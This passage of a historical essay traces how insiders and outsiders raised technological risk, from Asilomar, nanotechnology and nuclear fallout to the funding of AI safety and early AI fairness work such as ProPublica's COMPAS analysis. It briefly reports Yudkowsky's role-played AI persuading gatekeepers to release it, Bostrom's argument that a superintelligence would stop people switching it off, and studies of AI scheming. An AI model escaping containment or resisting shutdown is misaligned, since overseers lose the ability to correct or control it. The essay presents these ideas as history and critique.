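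Defenders of the narrow agenda can fairly say that it produced an agreement. The participants barely managed to agree on grades of containment in three and a half days, and discussing weapons or eugenics would have divided them further. According to Fredrickson, even Sheldon Krimsky, a sociologist who criticised the choice of participants and the limits on discussion, admitted that a more open process risked "losing control of the issues". The small size of the field also helped. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public (2025) that so few people did this work in 1975 that scientists could, in a way, keep it under control.

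Cambridge is evidence against the stronger claim that the public had to be kept out. Within months, its residents accepted roughly the rules that the scientists wanted. They started from the NIH guidelines, which grew out of Asilomar, so the two processes may have worked better in sequence than either would have alone. Scientists hoped that Asilomar's narrow agenda would prevent public controversy, but the people whose questions it excluded raised them again in city halls and in Congress.

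Historians still disagree about the 1975 Asilomar meeting. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that its legacy lies more in the model of scientists governing themselves than in any particular rule. Luis Campos, a historian who helped to organise a fiftieth-anniversary conference, said in a speech reported in Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* that people remember the meeting as an example of responsible self-government, a needless disruption of research, or an exclusive gathering of an elite. The anniversary conference brought 300 people from six continents to Asilomar, according to *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* in the Los Angeles Review of Books, and this time the organisers put biological weapons on the programme.

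### Nanotechnology

The alarm about nanotechnology came from the futurists who promised the most from it, rather than from leading researchers as in genetics. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) the engineer Eric Drexler imagined "assemblers", microscopic machines that would build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He expected them to bring abundance, very long lives and the settlement of space. He also warned that assemblers which copied themselves without limit might turn everything on Earth into "gray goo". That year he and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute to prepare the public for both possibilities.

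Granqvist and Laurila (2011), in *Rage against Self-replicating Machines*, studied how this vision fared in the United States between 1986 and 2005. They interviewed 16 officials, lobbyists, scientists and futurists, and analysed 52 issues of Foresight's newsletter, 262 items from the journal *Science*, transcripts of 12 congressional hearings and 327 news stories. They divided the history into three phases.

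In the first, which lasted until the early 1990s, mostly futurists used the word "nanotechnology". Newspapers mainly repeated the futurists' version of it, often in reviews of science fiction, and the few scientists who had heard of the idea thought it was science fiction. But in 1987 a British laboratory was already using the word differently, for any manufacture or measurement at a scale between 0.1 and 100 nanometres (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre). By that definition many physicists and chemists were already doing nanotechnology.

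During the 1990s scientists took up the word "nanotechnology" and some of the excitement around it. Their chief spokesman was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared the Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules. He later acknowledged that Drexler had inspired him to enter the field, and he spoke at Foresight's conferences in 1995 and 1997. In 1999 he told Congress that "these little nano things" would revolutionise industry and people's lives. Funding for medical research was rising sharply while funding for physics, chemistry and engineering stagnated. A lobbyist told Granqvist and Laurila that nanotechnology was a way to interest politicians in those three fields, and a physicist recalled "hyping way beyond Drexler" by researchers who wanted the money. In January 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a research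 programme worth billions of dollars.

Once scientists had the programme, the futurists became a liability. Public fear had recently done great damage to genetically modified food in Europe, and researchers worried that talk of grey goo might do the same to their field. One Stanford biophysicist told *Science* that the research community had to "divorce itself from the lunatic fringe". The pressure grew in 2002, when Michael Crichton published *Prey*, a best-selling novel about a swarm of escaped nanomachines. In April 2003 Peterson and the inventor Ray Kurzweil still dominated a congressional hearing on the social effects of nanotechnology with talk of long-term dangers, but no futurists took part in the programme's own workshop on the subject that December. Foresight received no government money, and by 2005 it had played down self-replicating machines and adopted a blander mission.

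The scientists tried to redirect attention to hazards they found more plausible, chiefly the possible toxicity of tiny particles, rather than telling the public that nanotechnology was safe. The case shows that insiders do not always prefer to talk about doom, since it was outsiders who warned of a distant catastrophe and established researchers who responded by pointing to a nearer, more measurable harm. That harm was worth studying, and raising it also helped the researchers keep control of their field.

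The evidence is stronger for the later phases than for the first. Granqvist and Laurila rely for the early years mainly on Foresight's own newsletter and on interviews given two decades later, and they acknowledge that both sources may be misleading. Their account also fits Smalley better than the many researchers who never borrowed anything from Drexler. New microscopes, which let physicists see and move single atoms, would have drawn scientists to this scale even without Drexler.

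### Drexler against Smalley

In December 2003 *Chemical & Engineering News*, a magazine for chemists, printed an exchange of letters between the two men. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the question as whether such devices are physically possible. Smalley had argued that they were not, for two reasons. An assembler would need many "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction, and the fingers, being made of atoms themselves, would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky, because an atom would bond to a finger and not come off. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold reactive molecules in position, much as the ribosomes in living cells do when they build proteins. Smalley answered that biological machinery works in water and can make only a limited range of materials, and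 ended by accusing Drexler of frightening children.

The chemistry mattered, but it does not explain why the dispute over nanotechnology took this form. Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, treat the dispute as part of a contest over what nanotechnology means, whose research counts and who may speak for the field. They emphasise that it appeared in magazines they call "para-scientific" media, which sit between specialist journals and the general press. Winning an argument there could influence chemists, politicians and investors without settling the technical question. The dispute also resembles the expulsion Gieryn describes, in which people who claim a monopoly on expertise exclude a rival.

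Drexler's supporters at the Foresight Institute claim, more simply, that Smalley attacked the vision because public fear threatened government funding. The New Atlantis (2004) adds that politicians believed they were paying for Drexler's molecular factories, not for stain-free trousers. Both sources are partisan, though what scientists told Granqvist and Laurila makes the charge about funding plausible. Funding cannot fully explain Smalley's position, however, because he had already dismissed the futurists' ideas in written testimony in 1999, before the programme existed and the scare that followed. He may well have wanted the funding and also believed, as a chemist, that assemblers were impossible.

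### Joy's essay and an answer to it

The scare began with Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems who had spoken at some of Foresight's events. "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", his essay in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*, argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were dangerous in a way that nuclear weapons were not, because their products might copy themselves and small groups could make them without rare materials or large factories. He concluded that people should give up the most dangerous lines of research. *Science* called Joy "nobody's Luddite", and the essay drew worldwide attention largely because he had written it.

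John Seely Brown, the chief scientist at Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, published a reply to Joy that same year. They objected that he had projected the technologies forward without considering how society would respond. Genetically modified food had seemed unstoppable a few years earlier, but consumers and campaigners had since stopped much of it in Europe. They argued that governments, markets, courts and protesters would act on the other technologies too, and would change what engineers built.

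Brown and Duguid's argument that society responds to new technology was a better answer to Joy than calling him a crank, and scholars of AI ethics often argue in a similar way. But it depends on the technology moving slowly enough for society to respond, as modified crops did. Joy was worried about things that might spread before anyone could act. Wiener had raised a similar concern in 1960 about machines that finish their work before their operators understand it. Brown and Duguid showed that Joy's forecast was incomplete, but a general argument about society could not establish whether people would have time to react to a particular technology.

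### Nuclear weapons

The people building nuclear weapons were the first to warn about them in any detail. In June 1945 a committee of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago, under the physicist James Franck, predicted an arms race and urged the American government to demonstrate the bomb on uninhabited land before using it on a city. The government did not take their advice. After the war some of the project's scientists founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and many lobbied successfully for a civilian agency to control atomic energy. In 1955 Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued a manifesto that warned of the end of the human race. Two years later it led to a meeting of scientists from both sides of the Cold War in the Canadian village of Pugwash, the first of a long series.

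People who needed access to secrets risked losing it if they dissented. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb and later opposed a crash programme to build a far larger one, lost his security clearance in 1954. But the movement was also concerned with fallout from nuclear tests, and nobody needed a clearance to discuss that. In March 1954 an American test in the Pacific dropped radioactive ash on Marshall Islanders and on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Tests were also spreading smaller amounts of fallout around the world. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American tests, assured the public that these amounts were too small to matter.

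A group of scientists and other citizens in St. Louis, among them the biologist Barry Commoner, checked part of that assurance by measuring strontium-90 from fallout in children's baby teeth. Strontium-90 falls on grass, passes through cows into milk, and settles in children's growing bones and teeth because the body treats it like calcium. In late 1958 the group began asking parents to send in the teeth their children lost, with details of where and when each child was born. The physician Louise Reiss, who directed the survey in its early years, reported in *Science* in 1961 that strontium-90 in the teeth had risen as testing increased. Families eventually contributed some 300,000 teeth.

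The survey measured exposure rather than illness, so it could not show how many children the tests would harm. But it gave parents a reason to oppose testing that did not depend on the prospect of nuclear war. People who feared for their children's bones and people who feared for civilisation could both demand an end to tests, because the explosions that spread strontium were also used to develop new weapons. The first Pugwash meeting had already considered both the hazards of radiation and the control of weapons.

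In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The evidence from the teeth was one influence among several, including the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened the American and Soviet governments the previous October. The treaty dealt much better with the present harm from fallout than with the feared catastrophe of nuclear war. Fallout declined, but testing continued underground, the arsenals kept growing, and much of the public lost interest. The alliance had been strong while a test ban served both concerns, and it weakened once governments had addressed fallout, the more visible one.

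### How far the cases apply to AI

Insiders in genetics and nanotechnology most readily admitted hazards that their own expertise could manage. Biologists could build safer laboratories and weaken their bacteria, and chemists could test particles for toxicity. Their expertise offered them no such role in deciding who should own the technology or whether to develop it at all. If the pattern holds for AI, it favours neither camp. A company can assign engineers to measure bias or develop alignment methods, but it will find it harder to accept a ban on face recognition or on building machines more capable than people.

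The nuclear case suggests that the two concerns can support each other when the same activity raises both. Bomb tests injured people and prepared for war, so campaigners could address both by demanding an end to testing. A program that scores defendants for bail is a different system from the one people fear might escape control, so fixing it does little to reduce that risk. The comparison works better where both complaints concern the same models or companies. Even then, AI campaigners have seldom had evidence as simple to show the public as fallout in children's teeth.

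Asilomar is a weaker precedent for AI than its fame suggests. In 1975 a few hundred people at most were doing this research, and most of them relied on public grants, so the NIH could enforce the rules by making them a condition of its funding. Competing private companies build the most advanced AI systems. Asilomar's scientists also had commercial interests, as the patent shows, but the rules came before the industry, which is the reverse of what happened in AI.

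Nanotechnology is the closest parallel to AI in its ideas, but the people who held those ideas fared very differently. Foresight's newsletter listed artificial intelligence among its interests as early as 1987, and its members, like the early AI safety community, combined enormous hopes with a fear of extinction. Established scientists could exclude Foresight's members because they controlled the grants, journals and workshops, and because Smalley had a chemist's argument that the feared machine was impossible. Sceptics of superhuman AI never had a comparable argument that most of their colleagues accepted. AI's futurists also found private donors, so their standing did not depend on a government programme. They gained money and posts, and when AI researchers met at Asilomar in 2017, deliberately imitating the biologists, people who feared superhuman machines were among the hosts. Drexler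 later joined Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a centre for research on existential risk, where he wrote about AI.

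## How did technologists and investors come to fund work on catastrophic AI?

The first people to raise money to prevent an AI catastrophe came from circles close to Drexler's. In the 1990s "transhumanists", who were enthusiasts for nanotechnology, life extension and thinking machines, argued on email lists. The best-known list belonged to the Extropians, who hoped that technology would free people from ageing and death. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the youngest transhumanists, was 17 when he wrote "Staring into the Singularity" in November 1996. The essay was about the moment when machines would overtake people and begin to improve themselves, as Good had imagined in 1965.

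Yudkowsky wanted that moment to come soon. In July 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who provided its first funding. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute stated on its tax forms that its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In 2001 it began developing a programming language for the task, but it abandoned the language two years later. By then Yudkowsky no longer believed that a superintelligent machine would necessarily follow human morality.

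Yudkowsky also doubted that people could contain such a machine. In March 2002 he played an AI confined to a computer, while a volunteer played the gatekeeper who could release it. The volunteer let him out, and so did gatekeepers in July 2002 and August 2005. He kept the conversations secret, so outsiders couldn't judge what had persuaded the gatekeepers.

When the institute began to worry about AI risk, it still wanted to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), but a safer one. According to its profile on LittleSis, a database of influential people and organisations, it turned its attention to risk in 2005. In 2007 its official purpose was to develop a "safe, stable" AGI, and in 2008 it gave a grant to help start OpenCog, a project to build AGI. In 2013 it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and turned to mathematical research. Its stated purposes still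 included building a smarter-than-human machine "with humane, stable goals" if that proved necessary.

### Private money for an unfashionable idea

Most academics regarded this work as "very fringe", the AI professor David Krueger told Transformer for *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models, compared their suspicion to what people feel towards "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". AI researchers also had reason to distrust grand predictions, because earlier ones had ended in "AI winters", periods when disappointed funders withdrew. Galanos's *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk* describes how researchers in the older, symbolic tradition remembered those winters and often criticised talk of existential risk. Specialists in neural networks, the technology behind today's systems, had for a time avoided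 the label "AI", partly because they feared raising unrealistic expectations.

Computer scientists had little practice in writing about the harm their inventions might do. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reported no known technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI at length. A year later, *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) still described AI safety as a "nascent research community" with no independent conference. American federal agencies have had limited interest in alignment research, as Transformer reports, so most organisations in the field have turned to private donors.

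Rich individuals could fund this work without having to persuade a review panel. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, matched $100,000 of other people's gifts to the Singularity Institute in the winter of 2005–06 and joined its board of advisers. He and his foundation remained important donors until 2015. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, read Yudkowsky's essays and sought him out. In December 2010, Tallinn and another donor, Edwin Evans, offered to match up to $125,000 in gifts to the institute. The institute found many of its recruits on LessWrong, a forum about clear thinking that Yudkowsky started in 2009, and several of its larger donors first came across the institute through his Harry Potter fan fiction.

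GiveWell, which would later become the field's most important donor, initially turned the institute down. It evaluates charities, and many early effective altruists followed its advice. By June 2010 people had asked it several times whether the institute deserved donations, according to GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010). Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, discussed the question with Tallinn in 2011, and Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, joined their first call. In 2012 Karnofsky explained on LessWrong why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. He thought its staff had neglected a safer design, a "tool" that answers questions instead of acting on its own, and doubted they had shown they could reduce the risk.

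Karnofsky later changed his mind about how important the cause was. GiveWell had begun working with Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, who planned to give away most of their fortune. The collaboration became Open Philanthropy, which made risks from AI a priority in March 2015.

### The steps to respectability

Philosophers took up the subject before most computer scientists did. Nick Bostrom, who had also taken part in the transhumanist discussions, wrote in 2003 about a machine with the sole goal of making paperclips, which turns everything within reach into them. Two years later he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he argued that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal, and that most goals would give it reasons to acquire resources and stop people from switching it off.

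By December 2014 the media were "buzzing" with Bostrom's book and with warnings from the physicist Stephen Hawking and from Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, according to the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) traced such statements from the press into American, British and European policy documents between 2014 and 2018. Galanos found that famous people with doubtful knowledge of AI had shaped the debate, while AI experts were largely absent from it.

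That criticism fits Hawking and Musk, but leading AI researchers did lend their names to the subject in January 2015, at a conference in Puerto Rico. The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn, the physicist Max Tegmark and others had founded the year before, hosted the meeting, and Tallinn helped to pay for it. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists an organising committee that included the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, senior researchers from Google and Microsoft, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. The organisers admitted no journalists and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission. Participants discussed jobs, legal liability, military systems and an intelligence explosion, but the programme had no session on discrimination. Musk and Bostrom spoke about an intelligence explosion, and Yudkowsky sat on a panel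 about it with DeepMind's Shane Legg.

An accompanying open letter asked for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", wording that people could accept without believing in a coming catastrophe. Over 70 researchers had signed by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), another body that Tallinn co-founded and Musk advised. Four days later, Musk's gift of $10 million for research became public. He gave the signatures as his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important" (quoted in Kumar, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, 2015).

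Nearly 300 teams applied for the money, and 37 won grants totalling about $7 million. MIRI received one for work on superintelligent systems, while others went to studies of employment, autonomous weapons and machines that can explain their decisions. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes the programme as the first to seek out mainstream academics for work on AI safety. One winner, Francesca Rossi, said it filled a gap in international funding.

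The programme only partly succeeded in attracting mainstream researchers. Reviewers favoured proposals under $100,000, and some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew, possibly because such a small grant was not worth applying for. GiveWell thought this might partly explain why the winning projects included little deep learning, the technique that would soon produce most of the progress in AI.

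### Asilomar again

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a second invitation-only conference at Asilomar, to agree on principles for AI. The organisers drew up a list from existing reports, revised it after surveying the guests, and had small groups rework it at the meeting. According to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), they kept only the principles that at least 90% of participants supported. The topics of the final 23 include privacy, shared prosperity, an arms race in autonomous weapons and machines that improve themselves.

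A threshold that high favours wording that few people object to, and the signatories still disagreed about priorities. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the principles but was uneasy about one that warned against assuming any upper limit to what AI could do. He thought it implied that superhuman AI was close, and called that idea "a distraction" from nearer problems such as job losses and terrorism. Tegmark had made a similar complaint about killer robots in 2015, saying that the *Terminator* films distracted people from "the real issues posed by future AI".

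Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, argue that the conference repeated the closed self-regulation of 1975, with the people developing a technology again meeting among themselves to decide what everyone else should worry about. Publicly funded scientists led the 1975 meeting, but Blue and Hogan describe the organisers of the second as wealthy people and institutions that all had a financial interest in AI, which they consider worse. They quote Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 meeting and wrote in 2008 that once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late".

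The comparison is fair when it comes to the guest list. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) mentions talks on law and the economy, but the meeting's star panel on superintelligence consisted mostly of entrepreneurs, computer scientists and philosophers. The charge about money is too sweeping, because Tegmark and other organisers were academics, though Tallinn and Musk had both invested in DeepMind. Only five of the 23 principles come under the heading of longer-term issues, so they do little to promote longtermism, contrary to Blue and Hogan's claim. Blue and Hogan name Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini among the missing critics, but both did their best-known work after the meeting. A stronger criticism is that none of the principles mentions discrimination, which journalists and researchers had already documented. The principles also had no body like the NIH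 to enforce them.

### The worry as a reason to build

By 2017 several people who feared superhuman AI were trying to build it. Shane Legg founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. The following year, Legg told a LessWrong interviewer that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century. He and Hassabis had met Thiel through the Singularity Institute's annual conference, and Thiel's venture fund, Tallinn and Musk all became early investors. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders asked it to set up an ethics board.

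OpenAI was partly a response to that sale. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran a start-up investment firm, wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. That December they and others announced OpenAI, a non-profit with $1 billion pledged by Musk, Thiel and others. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* credits "doomer" writing with inspiring Altman to found it. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", because he had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind get funding and influenced the decision to start OpenAI. The remark was partly a taunt, since Yudkowsky by then wanted the work stopped, but much of the history supports it.

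The case for building superhuman AI starts from the assumption that someone will develop it whatever cautious people do. Whoever develops it first will have the most influence over how safe it is, so cautious people should try to be first. The argument's weakness is that each new company adds to the competition, which makes the assumption more likely to be true and leaves less time to solve the safety problem.

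Open Philanthropy accepted a version of this argument in March 2017, when it gave OpenAI $30 million over three years and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy (2017) explained that it wanted close involvement with one of the few labs that employed top researchers, advanced the state of the art and openly aimed at "transformative" AI. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. It argued that researchers would probably need such labs to study safety effectively, and that the labs could make the subject more respectable. It also thought that if transformative AI arrived within about twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group that only studied the risks.

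The two organisations had not always agreed about those risks. OpenAI at first emphasised distributing AI widely, whereas Open Philanthropy thought developers might need to keep some breakthroughs secret. But they had close ties. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

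Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all its other AI safety grants combined. He suggested that OpenAI was mainly gaining approval from people worried about AI, rather than money. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records a grant to MIRI that October of $3.75 million, an eighth as much as OpenAI's grant, which also covered three years.

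One contributor to a later forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, defends the grant, saying that Altman had invited Open Philanthropy to take part without pressing for its money and that OpenAI would have existed anyway. OpenAI was more than a year old by the time of the grant. But it later reported that its non-profit had received about $130 million in total donations, far less than originally pledged, so Open Philanthropy had given nearly a quarter of the total. The contributor also says that Karnofsky pressed OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety, but concedes that a board member's influence is hard to establish.

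Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. They too argued that, if powerful AI was coming anyway, developers who cared about safety should be at the front. Tallinn led the first round of investment, which raised $124 million, and Moskovitz took part. Both investors were donating money to reduce the danger from AI, and now they also owned shares in a company that might create it.

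### The FTX money

Anthropic's second funding round, in April 2022, raised $580 million. Most of it came from Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who had become a billionaire through his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. His foundation had started the Future Fund that February and planned to give away at least $100 million within a year. Nick Beckstead, who ran the fund, had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. He had also taken part in Open Philanthropy's decisions on the 2015 grants and handled its 2017 grant to MIRI.

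In September 2022 the Future Fund offered prizes of between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that informed its basic assumptions about the future of AI. The contest was to last three months, but FTX went bankrupt in November. Beckstead added a note to *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* saying that the prizes would very probably never be paid, and encouraged entrants to submit their work to an Open Philanthropy contest instead. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Christiano had founded, said it would return its $1.25 million grant. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of defrauding FTX's customers, whose deposits had paid for many of his investments. In 2024 FTX's administrators sold its Anthropic shares for about $1.3 billion to help repay creditors.

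When FTX collapsed, the field lost a major donor and effective altruism's reputation suffered, but the work continued. Moskovitz and Tuna were still giving, and OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month, which drew far more public attention to AI risk than Bankman-Fried's money had.

### Four practices

Money alone does not explain why the community survived. Ahmed and colleagues, some of whom worked together at Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, attribute the community's cohesion and influence to four practices.

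Forums and career advice recruit people and keep them in touch. Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and debates the future of AI online. The student then takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. The forums also determine whose opinions count. Joining the AI Alignment Forum requires "significant trust" from existing members, and the moderators do not consider professional alignment work sufficient.

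Members use forecasts to judge how urgent the problem is. Someone who expects machines to match human abilities in five years, rather than fifty, has reason to leave a doctorate unfinished. Research papers turn the fear of catastrophe into problems that engineers can work on even if they do not share it. Many of these papers appear online before peer review or without it.

The Future Fund's contest combined a prize with forecasting by offering outsiders as much as $1.5 million for arguments that might change the fund's own expectations about AI. Few organisations offer strangers that much to inform their basic assumptions, which counts against the picture of a closed sect. But the fund still decided which assumptions mattered, as funders do when they choose the questions for a prize.

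Ahmed and colleagues described one community in depth and did not examine AI ethics in the same way, so their study cannot show which of the two is more closed. Other academic fields also have mentors, meeting places and favourite funders. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on their work to warn of a "monoculture" that relies heavily on trust and reputation, and proposes a code of conduct that would require researchers to share their materials in a form that outsiders can check and challenge.

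### Money and insularity since 2024

The community has grown quickly, but much of its money still comes from a few donors. Applications to MATS, a programme that trains new alignment researchers, have increased about twentyfold in three years, and effective altruists fund much of the programme. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups concerned with transformative AI, according to Transformer, a publication that Open Philanthropy also funds. By June 2025 it had directed more than $4 billion in grants across all its causes, according to Wikipedia's *Open Philanthropy*.

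The people who test AI systems often know the people who build them and the people who fund the tests. METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most capable models, began as a project of Christiano's Alignment Research Center. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier labs, and it has also hired people from Coefficient Giving. Christiano now leads safety work at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The researchers Transformer interviewed mostly thought that people handled these ties in good faith, and trust helps a small field that works fast. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that even the fastest academic conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI.

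The research itself has suffered. Many newcomers have chosen mechanistic interpretability, which uses the activity inside a model to work out how it reaches its answers. Specialists in language processing complain that these newcomers ignore mainstream publications and rediscover existing methods. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, calls the enthusiasm for interpretability "misguided" and attributes it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. Another group of researchers compared studies of "scheming" by AI systems with the ape-language experiments of fifty years ago, in which scientists who hoped to find language read too much into what the animals did. The group wanted stricter evidence because it took the danger of scheming seriously.

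*Studying People to Study AI* reports that, partly in response to criticism of its uniformity, the field has expanded to include technical work on governance and the safety of whole systems, not just of models. *Whose Safety?*, a critique published in November 2026, finds that change inadequate. It objects that AI companies write their safety frameworks internally, without consulting the communities their products affect. A typical framework requires action only once a model becomes capable of something catastrophic, so it requires none when a less capable model causes racial harm.

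### Was it an industry idea?

The fear of catastrophic AI is older than the AI industry. Wiener and Good wrote about machines beyond human control decades before Yudkowsky's institute opened in 2000, and even then no large company was openly trying to build artificial general intelligence. Hawking and Bostrom had no AI company to promote. Still, much of this history seems to support critics who call existential risk an industry idea, since DeepMind's founders helped to organise the 2015 conference and important donors to safety research held shares in AI companies. But one of the largest gifts to the Future of Life Institute, cryptocurrency that it valued at about $665 million in 2021, came from Vitalik Buterin, who made his fortune from the Ethereum network, not from AI.

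Some early advocates supported building such machines. The Singularity Institute meant to build one itself, and its conference helped DeepMind find an investor. Opposition hardened as the companies grew. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt. Tallinn invested in DeepMind and Anthropic, but he also co-founded the institute that in 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

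AI companies have gained considerable control over research on catastrophic AI risk, although the idea originated outside the industry. Companies own the most capable models, and many researchers believe they have to work for one of these companies to study them. Since around 2022, OpenAI and DeepMind have restricted what their staff may publish. A former OpenAI employee described teams of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers for unflattering implications, which discouraged researchers from starting some projects. Another former researcher there told Transformer that claims about how good AI would be faced "a much, much lower bar" than claims about its dangers.

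## How did present-day harms become the subject of ethicists and critics?

In 2020, about two years before OpenAI and DeepMind tightened their rules on publishing, Google had its own dispute over what its researchers could publish. The researchers involved studied discrimination and other present-day harms, and their community drew little from transhumanists or effective altruists. Its members came from the sociology of technology, civil rights law, journalism and computer science, and many worked for the companies whose products they examined.

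### Older roots

Scholars in science and technology studies examine how societies and technologies shape each other. Langdon Winner, a political theorist, argued in 1980 that the design of a machine or a road can determine who holds power over whom. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum made a similar argument about software in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996). They cited a flight reservation system that listed its owner's flights ahead of competitors', which mattered because travel agents mostly booked from the first screen. Some of this research came from company laboratories. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who helped found Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, worked at Xerox, where she studied why people struggled with a photocopier that was supposed to show them how to use it.

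American civil rights law provided a way to describe what was wrong with a biased program. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), an employer required a school diploma and minimum test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones and had no proven connection to the work. The Supreme Court ruled them illegal whether or not the company had meant to discriminate. Lawyers call this kind of discrimination disparate impact. The idea suits software because a program has no intentions but may still reject one group more often than another. In 2016 Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst examined how the doctrine would apply to hiring by algorithm and found large gaps in its protection.

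Barocas had already helped bring lawyers and computer scientists together in December 2014, when he and Moritz Hardt held a one-day workshop in Montreal alongside a large machine-learning conference. According to NeurIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, the organisers were responding to a White House report on "big data", which had warned that automated decisions could discriminate without anyone intending it. They asked how fairness might be formally defined and how a program could be both fair and accurate. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who had left a technology job in 2011 to write about such questions, was delighted. In mathbabe's *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), she recalled that nobody else had seemed to be thinking about them when she started.

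The workshop grew into a conference, first called FAT* and now FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency). It first met at New York University's law school in February 2018, with 17 papers and more than 450 people expected, according to FAccT. *Four Years of FAccT* (2022) found that most of the early papers were about fairness in machine learning, but that the share from law, social science and ethics rose between 2018 and 2021.

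### ProPublica's test of a risk score

Many American courts use software to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Julia Angwin, a technology reporter, recalled in The Markup that when she first heard of this, "it sounded like science fiction". In May 2016 she and her colleagues at ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, published an investigation of one such program, COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe.

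ProPublica's *Machine Bias* opened with two arrests in Florida. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old with a juvenile record of misdemeanours, and a friend had taken a child's bicycle and scooter. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, had shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools. COMPAS rated Borden a high risk and Prater a low one. Two years later, Borden had faced no new charges, while Prater was in prison for a large theft.

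Two cases cannot establish a pattern, so the reporters used Florida's open-records law to get the scores of all 18,610 people Broward County assessed in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that they kept only the defendants assessed before trial and matched them to later arrest records. They compared errors for 7,214 people. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters counted any score above 4 as "higher risk" and any new arrest within two years as reoffending.

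| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those who did not reoffend, share rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, share rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Of those rated higher risk, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the first two rows. COMPAS was about equally accurate for Black and white defendants, but its mistakes tended to overstate the risk posed by Black defendants and understate the risk posed by white ones. The questionnaire behind the score had no question about race, but it included questions about whether a defendant's parents had been to prison and how many of the defendant's friends took drugs.

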